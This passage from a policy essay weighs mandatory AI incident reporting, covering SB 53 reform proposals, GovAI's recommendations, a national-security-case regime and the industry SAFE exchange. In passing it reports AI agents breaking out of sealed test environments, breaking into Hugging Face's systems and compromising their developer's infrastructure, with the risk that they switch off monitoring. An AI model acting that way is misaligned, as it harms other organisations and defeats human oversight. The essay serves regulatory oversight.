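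A developer can also correct a hosted model for all its users at once, or go back to an earlier version, as airlines did with the A320's software. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

For a model still in training, the equivalent is to stop training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned run was still on hold, according to The Next Web. Stopping is therefore feasible, but a developer that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. A regulator could reduce that risk by making all developers stop.

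### Whether it is too early for these duties

One argument against broad reporting duties is that governments couldn't use the reports. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale doesn't exist yet. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI, so he isn't opposed to reporting itself. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments have collected data on software vulnerabilities for decades and companies resist security reporting less.

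Companies have reason to resist reporting harms, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a careful record of one in court. Courts have also started to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor thinks the risk of lawsuits makes the companies that best understand AI failures the most reluctant to write them down. A reporting duty without legal protection could make them even more reluctant.

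There is also no agreed standard for what counts as an AI incident or how to analyse one, and Matias and Zhang expect reports to be unreliable until one exists. If one company searches for incidents more thoroughly than another, it will appear more dangerous, as Tesla did in NHTSA's early figures. Early rules might also lock in a bad definition, which is one side of the evidence dilemma described by Ziosi and colleagues.

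The burden is easier to estimate. In 1983, the nuclear industry estimated that each report took 100 hours. At that rate, 50 AI reports a year would take the whole AI industry about two and a half person-years, a trivial amount of work for companies of this size. Reporting 20,000 incidents would take nearly 1,000 person-years, much of it from the security staff who should be fixing the problems.

The case for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reporting has already failed, as the delays in disclosing the Medicare and Gemini breaches showed. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Even Thallam, who blames ordinary security failures, thinks Congress could plausibly set up incident reporting.

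The objections are strong against a reporting rule with heavy penalties and a long list of vaguely defined events, but much weaker against one that requires a brief notice of a few observable events, such as a connection out of a sealed test environment or an agent's entry into another organisation's systems. The narrower rule commits the government to very little, and it would produce some of the evidence needed to write a better one. Arnold and Llerena would also let a company send only a simple notice when a full report would interfere with containing the incident.

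### What the reform proposals would add

Most of the proposals would change the reporting threshold. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would very likely cover the Hugging Face break-in and, because of the word "could", may also cover some near misses.

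It would not cover the false police tip or the visa applications, which involved no confidential information. It also would not cover damage inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's agents had also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. A regulator would want to know about that, because a model able to take over its developer's computers might be able to switch off the monitoring.

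Critics suspected OpenAI's motives because the request let it advertise how capable its unreleased models were. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, mocked its claim to have supported the bill but welcomed the request.

Two proposals would require broader reporting. GovAI's first two recommendations are to make near misses reportable and to include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, and of events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. They want regulators to be able to change the list through rulemaking, because some events will become less informative once everyone understands them.

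Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a model, a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a serious threat to national security. If an event weakened a claim in that argument, the company would have to report it within 24 hours of discovery. For example, a company that claimed its model couldn't help an amateur find software vulnerabilities would have to report evidence that the model had done so.

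This would neatly solve the problem of defining incidents in advance, because the threshold would follow from what the company had promised. But it would also encourage companies to promise as little as possible, so someone would have to check that their claims were specific. Ortega designed it for publicly released models, but notes that companies could also write such cases before release to cover internal use. They would have to do so for the regime to catch an escape by an unreleased model.

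Ortega's proposal would also provide the power that the states lack. A government agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with access to the model, and then require every relevant developer to strengthen its safeguards. That requirement is the closest equivalent to an airworthiness directive in any of these proposals. California's November plan includes a power to order an immediate shutdown, which would be quicker but would do less to fix the same weakness elsewhere.

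Three of GovAI's recommendations would make a company's account easier to check: independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data companies must keep. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker. Arnold and Llerena propose giving authorities the power to investigate, because nobody can predict every question a report should answer.

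The report by Ziosi and colleagues, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is mostly about making SB 53 work as it stands. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and relies on the government to verify their claims. The report describes how California triages incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also urges the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to assess models. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES, which suggests that the office is acquiring some of the expertise it needs.

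GovAI's last recommendation, for repair plans that someone checks, would add a duty to follow up and would spread the lessons to the rest of the industry. Arnold and Llerena also propose that states share reports with federal agencies and that governments be allowed to warn companies with the same vulnerability. They note that the EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so the United States could learn from reports filed in Brussels.

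To encourage candour, GovAI suggests pilot schemes that protect companies that report early. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a voluntary channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's aviation system as a precedent. SAFE would collect incidents and near misses in confidence, notify the organisations affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

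Accascina, who once reported himself to NASA after straying into restricted airspace, supports the idea. But he objects that SAFE, unlike NASA's system, would belong to the participating organisations, with governments only as observers. He fears that members would keep the lessons to themselves, so his CircleID article proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default.

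Flores adds that pilots report partly because they get limited immunity, which an industry group can't grant and lawmakers may not want to grant. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. A common record may be enough to attract companies that already want to share, but the railways' experience suggests that many others would stay out.

The response scale and exposure data get the least attention, and none of GovAI's seven recommendations includes either. Exposure could be measured in hours of agent activity, much as the NRC counts reactor trips per 7,000 hours of operation. Developers could probably estimate those hours roughly from their records of computing costs. The estimate would at least show whether escapes were becoming more common or companies were simply running more agents.
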